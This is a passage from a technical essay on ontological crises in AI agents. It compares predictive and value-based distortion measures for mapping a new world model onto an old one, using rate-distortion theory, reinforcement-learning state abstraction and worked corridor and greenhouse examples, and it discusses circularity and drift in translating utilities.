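- In another sequence, every third symbol shows whether the two random symbols before it differ. Eight causal states are needed here for full prediction. Four states have a third of the rate and capture half of the information, and capturing 90% takes about 70% of the full rate.

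Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, point out that computing such trade-offs from raw sequences quickly becomes impractical, because the resources needed typically grow exponentially with the length of the pasts and futures. They show that it works much better to find a maximally predictive model first and then compress it. This suits an agent in an ontological crisis, which already has a better model and wants to simplify it. They also warn that for many processes, perhaps most, the exact causal states would take infinite memory, so some loss is unavoidable.

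### How much a lost prediction can cost

The best argument for predictive distortion is a guarantee that covers every decision at once. Suppose that utility depends on the agent's action and on the outcome $Y$, and that its highest and lowest values differ by $R$. Compare the best an agent can do when it sees the new state $X$ with the best it can do when it sees only the old state $Z$. If the bridge loses $\Delta I$ nats of information about $Y$, then

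$$\text{loss of expected utility} \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\frac{\Delta I}{2}}.$$

A nat is the unit of information that results from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. The proof takes four steps:

1. An agent that sees only $z$ can imagine a new state, drawn at random from the probabilities $p(x \mid z)$, and take the action that would be best if the imagined state were real. This may be a poor policy, but the best policy available from $z$ does at least as well.
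2. Compare this agent with one that sees the real state. Given $z$, real and imagined states have the same probabilities, and so do the outcomes. The only difference is that the real state can be correlated with the outcome. Its joint probabilities are $p(x,y \mid z)$, while those of the imagined state are $p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)$.
3. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between these joint probabilities, averaged over $z$, is the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$. Because the bridge depends only on $X$, this equals $I(X;Y) - I(Z;Y)$, which is $\Delta I$.
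4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that if two distributions have a divergence of $D$ nats, no event's probability differs between them by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. The average of a quantity with range $R$ then differs by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$.

*Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) gives this proof and credits it to Or Ordentlich. It traces the first published version of the bound to *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues, 2021). *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) had already proved closely related bounds for a learner that doesn't know the parameters of its statistical model. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) replaces the Kullback-Leibler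 divergence with other divergences and gets tighter bounds in some of its numerical examples. Its results also cover random bridges.

The bound depends on the utility function only through its range, so a designer could choose the bridge before anyone has worked out what the agent should value. Györfi and colleagues make this point about statistical predictions. They think earlier writers had overlooked that, for a given rate, the information bottleneck minimises an upper bound on the loss that holds for every decision problem with the same range. They also prove that a map that loses no information about $Y$ harms no decision problem, and that any other map harms at least one, though that problem may not matter to anyone.

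In the greenhouse example, suppose that the weather and the leak both last until tomorrow, and let $Y$ be tomorrow's state. The weather bridge loses only the information about leaks, which is 0.056 nats. Utility has a range of 100 units, so the guarantee gives a bound of $100\sqrt{0.056/2}$, or 16.7 units.

The actual loss depends on the decision the agent faces. Suppose an unguarded leak does 100 units of damage, and the agent can prevent all of it with a precaution that uses 1 unit. An agent that sees leaks takes the precaution only when there is a leak, so it loses 0.01 units on average. An agent behind the weather bridge can take the precaution every day and lose 1 unit, or never take it and lose $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ unit on average. Either way it does 0.99 units worse than the agent that sees leaks, which is well within the bound.

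Other measures of loss give tighter limits. For squared errors, Xu and Raginsky use a bound that is proportional to the lost information instead of its square root. For the agent's estimate of its own utility in the greenhouse, this bound is 280, while the actual mean squared error is 99. Györfi and colleagues describe an even tighter limit for an investor who reinvests everything each period and wants the highest long-run growth rate. If the investor sees only a compressed version of some market information, the growth rate falls by no more than the information lost.

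### Common detail against rare stakes

A limit of 16.7 units is of little use to the greenhouse agent, because an agent with no information could take the precaution every day and lose only 0.99 units. The agent behind the weather bridge does no better, even though it knows almost everything about tomorrow.

The guarantee also ranks the bridges badly, because the only one of the three that harms this decision has the lowest bound. The mixed bridge loses 0.515 bits, so its bound is 42 units, and the leak-only bridge loses 2 bits, so its bound is 83. Both keep the leak, so their actual loss on the precaution is zero.

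This happens because the measure counts bits regardless of what they are about. Xu and Raginsky's analysis of logarithmic loss shows when such a measure is exactly right. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome and is penalized by the logarithm of one over the probability assigned to what happened. If the forecaster has only $Z$, the average penalty rises by exactly $\Delta I$. Predictive distortion is therefore the true loss for an agent whose only goal is to forecast well under this penalty. Such an agent gains as much from a bit about the weather as from a bit about leaks, and far more of the bits are about the weather.

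If the leak is rarer and more destructive, the weather bridge can lose much less information but about as much value. Suppose that a leak has a probability of one in a million and does a million units of damage, while the precaution still costs 1 unit. The bridge now loses only about 0.00002 bits, so dropping the leak seems to do almost no harm. The actual loss is still about 1 unit, because the agent again has to take the precaution every day or gamble. The guarantee has risen to about 2,700 units. If the damage and the cost of the precaution were both a thousand times greater, the actual loss would be too, but the information lost wouldn't change. The size of the stakes therefore has no effect on which bridge is best when predictive distortion is the measure.

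A narrower $Y$ would easily fix the greenhouse example. If $Y$ is whether there is a leak tomorrow, the leak-only bridge loses nothing and the weather bridge loses everything. But someone then has to know that leaks matter most, and the view was attractive because it didn't require such knowledge. Tishby and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of $Y$ determines which features are relevant in their method. They discuss problems where an extra variable, such as a transcript, is already available. For a sequence of measurements, Still and colleagues argue that the future data are the natural choice, which makes sense if the aim is to forecast the data. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, instead have the user specify which observable to predict, since scientists often don't want to predict a system's whole detailed state.

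A narrow $Y$ can also leave out something valuable. If $Y$ consists of the agent's future sensor readings, and no sensor detects leaks, then a leaking greenhouse and a sound one have the same predicted future. A bridge can merge them without adding any distortion, even though a leak does 100 units of damage. The claim that anything valuable must show up in some prediction is plausible only if $Y$ covers everything that might happen. But then $Y$ also includes all the worthless details, which can take up space in the bridge and leave less for the valuable ones.

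### Keeping almost everything

A defender can reply that the problem is the tight budget. If a bridge keeps nearly all the predictive information, it doesn't matter that the measure treats all bits alike, because hardly any are missing. In the greenhouse, full prediction takes only about 4% more bits than the weather alone. An agent with eight old states could keep both the weather and the leak and lose nothing on any decision.

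This reply works well when the old model has plenty of states. For example, a bridge into the temperature agent's old model could carry a great deal of detail and still have a short description. The reply also needs fewer bits when most of the detail in the new model predicts nothing, as in the sequence where 0.92 of 2.25 bits were enough.

It fails when the old model has too few states, as in the corridor and the greenhouse, because no bridge can then avoid the loss. Many ontological crises are difficult because the old model is too coarse to express a new distinction.

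The reply can also become expensive when nearly all of the detail affects the future. Marzen and DeDeo derive a lower limit on the rate for an environment with $N$ equally likely states in which every confusion has a penalty of at least $d_{\min}$. Keeping the average penalty at $D$ or less, where $D$ is below $d_{\min}$, takes at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{D}{d_{\min}}\right)\log_2 N$$

bits. For a world with a million independent yes-or-no details, $\log_2 N$ is a million. Holding the average penalty to half of the smallest one would then take at least 500,000 bits. And where the exact causal states need infinite memory, no finite rate keeps everything.

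Even a generous budget raises the question of how much loss is small enough. Turning the guarantee around, a designer who will accept a loss of at most $\delta$ units needs

$$\Delta I \le 2\left(\frac{\delta}{R}\right)^2.$$

To guarantee a loss of at most 1 unit in the greenhouse, the bridge can lose no more than 0.0002 nats, which is 280 times less than the weather bridge loses. If the worst leak causes a loss of a million units, the limit falls to two trillionths of a nat. The right amount of predictive detail depends on $R$, and $R$ depends on the agent's utilities, so the designer has to consult them.

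## Second view: measure distortion by the value that is lost

A designer who has to consult the agent's utilities anyway can use them to define the distortion measure. Value distortion is the error that a bridge causes in utility, long-run value or the choice of action. The agent needs the bridge to pursue a goal, so the bridge should use its bits for distinctions where a mistake would make the agent do worse at that goal. In the greenhouse, this means keeping information about the leak and dropping information about the weather.

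Unlike predictive distortion, value distortion depends on the stakes. If we replace the leak with the one-in-a-million disaster described earlier, the weather bridge's mean squared utility error rises from 99 to about a million, but the loss from worse decisions stays at about 1 unit. Both are reasonable measures of lost value, and here they differ by a factor of about a million.

### Three readings of value in the corridor

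The corridor shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose again that the five new places are equally likely and that somebody has confirmed that the goal is the right end. The long-run value of a place is the total utility the agent will collect from there if it acts optimally, with each step of delay multiplying utility by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at the right end forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and each step farther from it lowers the value by 10%.

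| What the bridge keeps | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 | Rate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Long-run value | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 2.32 |
| Best action | right | right | right | right | right | 0 |

Telling good places from bad ones again takes 0.72 bits. Each distance to the goal has a different long-run value, so preserving those values takes all 2.32 bits. Preserving the best action takes zero bits, because the best action is always to step right. In the greenhouse, the leak-only bridge is best under all three readings, so their disagreement is easy to miss.

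Keeping the best action can take more bits than separating the goal from the other places. If the goal were in the middle of the corridor, separating it would still take 0.72 bits, but the agent would need at least 0.8 bits to know which way to step.

The right reading depends on what the agent does with the old state. De Blanc's agent looks up the old utility and can then plan in the new model, which already describes how the places connect. It can work out long-run values and best actions from there, so 0.72 bits are enough. Errors in utility add up over time, so if the translated utility is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, long-run value can still be off by as much as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\varepsilon$ here. An agent that plans in the old model knows only which old place it is in, so it may need many more bits. An agent that looks up a stored action needs no information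 about its place, but it isn't pursuing a goal, and it would keep walking right even if the designer moved the goal to the left end.

Long-run value also determines how to fit five places into four. In the old corridor the values are 7.29, 8.10, 9.00 and 10.00, so new places 2 to 5 match old places 1 to 4 exactly. New place 1 must also map to old place 1, which overstates its value by 0.73. This bridge matches places by their distance from the goal and merges the two leftmost ones, whereas de Blanc's search, which ignored the goal, split the middle place. Merging the two ends would be the worst choice by this measure, although it lost no more predictive information than merging two neighbours.

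### From the whole model to the best action

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, have long compared such readings. They use the term "state abstraction" for a map that groups states together. They usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, probabilities for the next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

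*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises them and what each guarantees. The table orders them from finest to coarsest and adds the number of bits each takes in the corridor.

| What all states in a group share | Bits in the corridor | Does planning with the groups give an optimal policy? |
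|---|---|---|
| The one-step model: rewards and chances of reaching each group, for every action | 2.32 | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | 2.32 | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | 2.32 | Yes |
| The best action and its value | 2.32 | Yes |
| The best action | 0 | Not always |

Each property implies the ones below it, so moving down the table can merge more states but never forces a group to split. The standard example of the first kind is bisimulation, which treats two states as the same only if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states under every action. According to *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, bisimulation differs slightly from the first kind and can merge more states. In the corridor, the first four kinds all keep the five places apart. Only the last kind merges any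 of them, and the guarantee fails for that kind.

Walsh and colleagues show the failure in a small grid world. Each state has coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One useless action changes the colour, at a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter at a fixed penalty. To keep the value of every action, an abstraction needs the colour and both coordinates. To keep the best action and its value, it needs only the coordinates, because the colour affects only the penalty for a useless action. To keep just the best action, it needs only X. But an agent that plans with X alone finds a suboptimal policy, because the abstraction merges states that have the same best action but different values.

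The same thing happens in the corridor if all five places form one group. Both actions lead back to that group and have the same average reward, so a planner has no basis for choosing "step right" over the other action. That label would have to come from outside the grouped model.

The 0.72-bit bridge isn't in the table because none of the five kinds keeps only immediate reward. It happens to support planning in the corridor, because from the group of places without reward, a step right reaches the goal a quarter of the time and a step left never does. If the goal were in the middle, a step in either direction would reach it a quarter of the time, and the planner would again have no reason to prefer one direction.

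### From an expert's actions to whole environments

The five kinds are exact, so they don't say which errors to accept when the old model is too small. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, used rate-distortion theory to answer this for an agent that learns by watching an expert. The expert's policy is $\pi_E$, and the source distribution $\rho_E$ gives each state a weight according to how often the expert visits it, with later visits discounted. They wanted the abstraction $\phi$ that minimises

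$$|S_\phi| + \beta\, E_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(\phi(s))\big],$$

where $|S_\phi|$ is the number of groups and the second term is the value an agent loses if it sees only the groups.

They knew of no efficient way to solve this, so they minimised a different quantity:

$$H(S_\phi) + \beta\, E_{s \sim \rho_E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big)\big].$$

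This is an information bottleneck in which the relevant variable is the expert's action. Abel and colleagues prove that a function of the bottleneck objective is an upper bound on the first objective. One step of the proof shows that if the average divergence between the two policies is at most $k$, the loss in value is at most $\sqrt{2k}$ times the highest possible value. With $k = 0.02$ the loss is at most a fifth of that value, but once $k$ reaches 0.5 the bound is no longer useful.

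In the corridor, an expert who always steps right takes the same action everywhere, so the best abstraction by this measure puts every place in a single group. Abel and colleagues considered using one group for each action but rejected the idea because an expert who sometimes acts at random has no such grouping, groups this coarse can make learning harder, and they wanted a theory that allows some loss.

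Their first experiment used Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. The expert followed the best route to a corner but took a random action 5% of the time, which kept the divergence finite. In 500 runs with $\beta$ between 0 and 4, the algorithm collapsed the grid to about one state at $\beta = 0$ and used more states to match the expert better as $\beta$ rose. Some of the policies did slightly better than the expert because they left out its random mistakes.

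The choice of expert also determines how much each state counts. An expert who starts at the left end of the corridor spends about 66% of their discounted time at the right end. With those weights, keeping all five long-run values takes 1.61 bits instead of 2.32. A state the expert never visits has no weight.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the expert with the calculations that a planner performs. A planner can evaluate a policy $\pi$ by starting with any guess $v$ at the value of each state and repeatedly looking one step ahead:

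$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy takes in state $s$, $r$ is its reward and $s'$ is the next state. This calculation is a Bellman update, and repeating it converges to the policy's true value. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and set of functions $v$ if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

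A value-equivalent model can describe the world very poorly. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, a step right from the middle leads to new place 4, which is worth 9. A false model in which that step leads to the right end with probability 0.71 and to the left end with probability 0.29 also gives an average value of 9. If the long-run values in the table are the only function that matters, a planner loses nothing by using the false model.

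Adding policies or functions rules out such models. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks until only the true one remains. They also show how quickly this can happen when the rewards are known and there are finitely many states. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the transition probabilities have at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

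degrees of freedom left. For the corridor, the policies "always left" and "always right" and five independent functions reduce this to zero. A designer who wants the model to work for every goal therefore has to get every prediction right.

They also prove that fitting a model to predict transitions can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, minimises an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it can use a limited model's capacity on detail that doesn't affect value, as the weather bridge does. Their theory compares models with the same states, so applying it to a bridge would require mapping a state from the new model to the old one, looking one step ahead there, and comparing the result with the new model's update.

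Exact equivalence may still be too demanding for a limited agent. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, allow approximate equivalence and change what the agent compresses. Their agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and its beliefs give a probability to each possible environment $\mathcal{M}$. Those beliefs are the source distribution, so a whole environment takes the place of a single state. The distortion between an environment and its simplified version $\tilde{\mathcal{M}}$ is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates:

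$$d(\mathcal{M}, \tilde{\mathcal{M}}) = \sup_{\pi, v, s} \big| (\mathcal{T}^{\mathcal{M}}_{\pi} v)(s) - (\mathcal{T}^{\tilde{\mathcal{M}}}_{\pi} v)(s) \big|^2 .$$

As in ordinary rate-distortion theory, the agent looks for the simplification with the lowest rate, $I(\mathcal{M}; \tilde{\mathcal{M}})$, whose average distortion is at most $D$. This lowest rate is $R(D)$.

In each episode, the agent draws one environment from its beliefs, simplifies it, follows the best policy for the simplified version, and updates its beliefs based on what happens.

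Arumugam and Van Roy bound the agent's expected regret, which is the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar{\Gamma}\, K\, R(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}.$$

The first term is the value lost while learning the simplified environment. It is lower when there is less to learn, and it grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The second term is the value lost because of the simplification, which recurs in every episode. With ten steps and $D = 0.0001$, this loss comes to 0.2 units per episode, out of a possible 10. A smaller $D$ therefore suits an agent that has longer to learn and act.

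The constant $\bar{\Gamma}$ limits the squared regret the agent can incur for each unit of information it gains. The bound assumes that such a limit exists, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave the proof to future work. They illustrate the benefit of simplification with an agent that faces many tasks at once, where the $n$th task has rewards of at most $1/n$. An agent that tries to identify the true environment keeps learning about every task, while one that accepts some distortion can ignore tasks whose rewards are too small to matter.

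The distortion in this bound has to cover every deterministic policy, so it is an approximate form of the second row in the table of abstractions. Arumugam and Van Roy also try a measure that compares only the values of actions under the best policy, as in the third row. This measure gives a better regret bound when there are many states, because the bound grows with the square root of the number of states rather than linearly.

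### Compressing states and actions together

All of these methods keep the original actions, which prevents some useful mergers. If the goal is in the middle of the corridor, new places 2 and 4 are mirror images. Bisimulation must group them separately because a step right reaches the goal from one but moves away from it at the other. They could share a group if the abstract action were "step towards the goal". An MDP homomorphism is an exact abstraction that allows this because it maps state-action pairs, so the same abstract action can stand for different physical ones.

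*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, June 2026) makes such maps random and allows errors. A soft state-action abstraction consists of two encoders and two decoders. The state encoder $\nu_S(\bar{s} \mid s)$ gives the probability that a detailed state $s$ becomes an abstract state $\bar{s}$, as a bridge does. The action encoder $\nu_A(\bar{a} \mid s, a)$ does the same for actions and can depend on the state. The decoders map back to detailed states and actions. To find the effect of an abstract action, one decodes it, takes the step in the detailed model and encodes the result. De Blanc's formula includes the same sequence. The reward of an abstract action is the average reward of the detailed state-action pairs it decodes to.

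For the distortion, Rosas compares what a planner would calculate by looking one step ahead. Write

$$(BV)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E\big[V(s')\big]$$

for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when later states have values $V$. A distortion is Bellman-compatible, for a class $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions, if

$$d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) \ge \sup_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \big| (BV)(s,a) - (BV)(u,b) \big|.$$

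Two pairs can then be close only if exchanging them would make little difference to the calculation for any function in the class. A common choice is

$$d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) = |r(s,a) - r(u,b)| + \gamma\, W_\rho\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid u,b)\big).$$

$P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $W_\rho$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one forecast into the other. The distance $\rho$ between states can itself come from $d$, so that two states are far apart if they lead to states far apart. The distortion is then a bisimulation metric, and the states at distance zero are those that bisimulation would merge. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance is finite for any two forecasts in a finite model.

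A bisimulation metric is conservative because it accounts for bad policies as well as good ones. In the original corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between the right end and its neighbour is 5.26, although their long-run values differ by only 1. The 5.26 comes from an agent that alternates between stepping left and right, starting with left. This agent is at the goal every second step if it starts at the right end, but never reaches it if it starts next door.

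The main theorem splits the error in value into two parts. Suppose a planner has calculated values for the abstract states. Translate these values back to the detailed states as $V$, and let $V^*$ be the true long-run values. Then

$$\max_s |V(s) - V^*(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The learning error is how much one more round of planning would change the abstract values. The abstraction error is the average distance between a state and its reconstruction after encoding and decoding, for the state where that average is largest. The proof first bounds the distance between $V$ and $V^*$ by the change that one detailed Bellman update would make, divided by $1-\gamma$. It then splits that change into the two errors. With $\gamma = 0.95$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies by 20, so small errors can still permit a large loss.

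Rosas derives from this split the rule that a learner should start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the level of the abstraction error. At that point, more planning at the same resolution would bring little benefit.

To produce abstractions of different sizes, he minimises

$$I(\bar{S};S) + \lambda\, I(\bar{A};S,A \mid \bar{S}) + \beta\, \bar{\Delta},$$

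where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average distortion. The first term is the rate for states, and the second is the extra information that the abstract action carries once the abstract state is known. Raising $\lambda$ makes action information more expensive, and $\beta$ works as before. With deterministic encoders and no distortion, the solutions are the exact groupings of bisimulation and MDP homomorphisms. If the actions stay as they are, only the choice of a state map remains.

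### How much the tasks could be compressed

Rosas tested the method on three small tasks. In his version of Four Rooms, the agent walks to one of four goals. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and delivers them to a depot, and in DoorKey, it fetches a key to open a door and reach the goal. The table gives the size of each abstraction as a fraction of all state-action pairs. The adaptive figures come from the first checkpoint with an optimal policy, and the last two columns show how far that abstraction reduced the states and the actions.

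| Task | State-action pairs | State bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive abstraction | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 | 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 | 0.357 |

Exact state bisimulation saves nothing in any of the tasks, just as keeping every value takes all 2.32 bits in the corridor. The adaptive abstraction is smaller because it only has to preserve enough for an optimal policy. Its savings come mostly from merging states in Four Rooms and from merging actions in Taxi, where picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places.

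The savings look smaller in bits. A size of 0.318 means that the abstraction carries as much information as 529 equally likely pairs, or about 9.0 bits instead of 10.7. For Taxi the figure falls from 11.6 to 8.9 bits, and for DoorKey from 10.2 to 7.3. The comparison with bisimulation is also somewhat uneven, because the bisimulation column counts groups while the adaptive column measures information. The information measure is lower when the abstraction rarely uses some labels or assigns them at random.

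In a fourth test, an agent looked after a ring of two to seven computers and could restart one at a time. Each computer was more likely to fail when its neighbours were down. As the ring grew, the abstraction needed a smaller fraction of the information to reach 99% of full performance. Among the features that Rosas checked, the abstract states carried the most information about local patterns of failure, followed by the number of failed computers. A person might use these features to describe the ring, and Rosas had not specified them in advance.

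These results are a proof of principle. The tasks are small enough for a computer to list every state, and the program was given the exact rewards and transition probabilities. The experiments also used a simplified solver, which fits a single encoder to state-action pairs and gives the same weight to state and action information. Rosas separated the two rates afterwards, so the experiments didn't test the effect of weighting them differently.

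The guarantee is also weaker than the theorem suggests, because the theorem uses the distortion of the worst state, while the program minimises an average and uses it to decide when to refine. Rosas shows that the worst case can exceed an average of the same distortion by a factor of one over the probability of the rarest state. In the greenhouse, each combination of a leak and a type of weather has a probability of 0.25%, so the factor would be 400.

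For an agent in an ontological crisis, the most serious limit is that the program needs a reward for every detailed state and action as input. Grimm and colleagues likewise compare models against the environment's true rewards, the agent in Arumugam and Van Roy's theory receives a reward after every step, and Abel and colleagues rely on an expert who already acts well in the detailed world. An agent that has just replaced its world model needs a bridge to obtain utilities for the new states, but every result here assumes that it has those utilities, or an expert who acts on them, before it chooses a bridge.

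## Whether weighting by value is circular

Value distortion compares the utility of a new state with that of the old state that represents it, but the agent has no utility for the new state until it has a bridge. So the agent seems to need a bridge to measure the distortion it would use to choose that bridge.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, reaches the same difficulty by thinking about human values. People value things like trees and the happiness of others, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are latent variables, which a model contains but nobody observes directly. A utility function over latent variables is defined only inside the model that contains them, so Wentworth calls it a "type error" to ask whether the real world satisfies it. An AI helping someone can use that person's model and risk bad predictions, or use a better model in which the things the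 person values may not exist.

### Every bridge gets a perfect score

One could try to fill the gap with the bridge itself, by setting $U'(x) = U(\phi(x))$ and then measuring the distortion. The following proof is original and shows why this fails. For any deterministic bridge,

$$E\big|U'(X) - U(\phi(X))\big| = \sum_x p(x)\,\big|U(\phi(x)) - U(\phi(x))\big| = 0.$$

The same holds for squared error and any other measure that depends only on the two utilities and is zero when they agree. Every deterministic bridge has zero distortion, so we can choose between them only by size. The smallest bridge sends every new state to a single old state, which takes zero bits, and it doesn't matter which old state that is.

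The corridor has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ deterministic bridges, and all of them score zero. If the agent maps every place to old place 4, it counts as being at its goal wherever it stands, and if it maps every place to old place 1, it can never reach its goal. In both cases, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Requiring the bridge to use all four old places doesn't help much. That leaves 240 bridges, which all have a rate of 1.92 bits if the new places are equally likely. Only 36 of them give a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else.

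A random bridge can score worse than zero because it may spread a new state over old states with different utilities, and their average then differs from the individual utilities. The only effect of this penalty is to favour deterministic bridges.

### Starting from a guess

Starting with a guess and improving it sometimes makes a loop like this harmless. Suppose the agent starts with some deterministic bridge $\phi_0$ and uses $U_0(x) = U(\phi_0(x))$ as its first estimate of the new utilities. It then finds the smallest bridge $\phi_1$ that keeps the average of $|U_0(x) - U(\phi_1(x))|$ at or below $D$, recomputes the utilities as $U_1(x) = U(\phi_1(x))$, and repeats.

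If $D = 0$, the new bridge must send each state to an old state with the same utility as before. The lowest-rate way to do this is to send all states of equal utility to one old state. This leaves every utility unchanged, so the second round repeats the same problem with nothing left to improve, and $\phi_0$ determines the result.

De Blanc's corridor bridge shows this. It isn't deterministic, but both destinations of the middle place have zero utility, so the reasoning still applies. The first round lowers its rate from 1.77 bits to 0.72, and later rounds change nothing. If the agent had started with a bridge that swapped the two ends, the rate would also have fallen to 0.72 bits, but the agent would walk to the left end for good.

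If $D$ is positive, the utilities can drift. The distortion in round $j$ is the average change in utility from $U_{j-1}$ to $U_j$, so after $k$ rounds the triangle inequality gives

$$E\big|U_k(X) - U_0(X)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} E\big|U_j(X) - U_{j-1}(X)\big| \;\le\; kD.$$

The utilities can move this far even when each round changes them only slightly. Suppose four equally likely new states have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there is an old state for each of these values, and no round may change any state's utility by more than 1. One of the lowest-rate choices in the first round sends the three lowest states to the old state worth 2 and leaves the fourth at 4. The second round can then send everything to the old state worth 3. The lowest state has gained 2 units, the most that two rounds allow, and the agent no longer has a goal because every state has the same utility. Comparing each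 round with the original utilities, $U_0$, would have prevented this, because no old state is within 1 unit of both 1 and 4. But $U_0$ would then be a fixed standard that the procedure could never correct.

The same sum applies to an agent that replaces its world model $k$ times and translates from the latest version each time. One forum comment suggests that the agent should always assign value in its original model, or should redefine its values only once the old and new models yield the same answers to questions of value. The first option prevents the drift, but the agent must still translate from each new model to the original. The second assumes that the agent can already use the new model to answer questions of value.

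### Whether consistency is enough

Someone could accept the circle and ask only that the agent's values be consistent once it has finished. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* considers this with imaginary people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some might stop valuing warmth, while others might value the particle motion as they used to value warmth. Both outcomes are consistent, and neither group wants to change. A confused person who wants only to be consistent therefore has no reason to choose one over the other.

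The proof above gives a more extreme version of the same result, since every deterministic bridge agrees perfectly with itself. Dropping warmth corresponds to the bridge that makes all states equally good.

Arbital recommends the other outcome, that if something valuable turns out to consist of certain parts, those parts should by default inherit its value. The article admits that one "could" call part of its argument circular, because it uses the notion of "should" to argue for keeping that notion. It tries to avoid depending on this by appealing to something outside the circular argument, the intuitions of someone who hasn't settled on any rules yet and presumably doesn't want to end up indifferent to everything.

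The default also doesn't determine what to value when an old concept covers several things. If people had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, they could keep valuing both after learning that the two have different physical causes, or decide that they had only ever cared about one.

### Cases whose value is known

A known case is a situation that the agent can describe in both models and whose value somebody knows. Because the two models share actions and sensor symbols, the agent can work out which state each model assigns to the record of a particular afternoon. Two known cases with different values rule out the bridge that sends everything to one state.

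Suppose we tell the corridor agent that the new right end is worth 1 and the new left end is worth 0. The three inner places can each still map to an old place worth 0 or 1, so eight translated utilities remain possible. Choosing the lowest rate, 0.72 bits, reduces these to two: one where only the right end is worth 1, and one where every place except the left end is. Under the second, an agent at new place 2 has already reached its goal.

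De Blanc similarly suggests, at the end of his paper, that a designer could write a single model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. He doesn't say how it should generalise. A natural rule is that similar states have similar values, but a measure of similarity is itself a kind of distortion measure. A bisimulation metric won't work here because it needs the rewards of the new states. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares also treats learning values from labelled examples as a method with open problems.

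The designer's choice of cases matters. In the greenhouse, a random sample of 100 days has a 37% chance of containing no leak. Even if it contains one, the person labelling the days may miss it. Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but misses killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people mostly want to keep mass killings out of the news. And some cases can never be labelled reliably. If you pay to have your name etched on a plaque on a spacecraft, you may never find out whether anyone did it, even though you care.

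It would be better to ask about the cases on which candidate bridges disagree. The tutorial *Ontology identification* raises this possibility and asks how an AI could find such cases and ask its programmers about them. It also points out that the AI may no longer be able to identify the people it should ask. If its instructions define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has to translate "programmer" before it can ask about "carbon".

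Known cases can also show that no map from the new model to the old one is adequate. A translated utility is always an old utility or an average of several, so it can't fall outside the range of the old ones. If no old state is worth less than −1 and somebody reports that a leak is worth −100, the designer has to extend the utility function itself.

### What past choices can show

If nobody can state the values of known cases, the agent's earlier behaviour might reveal them. Learning from an expert, described earlier, formalises this idea. The corridor agent has always stepped right. The table compares several translated utilities with this history, assuming that the five places are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. A utility fits the history if always stepping right is one of the best policies under it.

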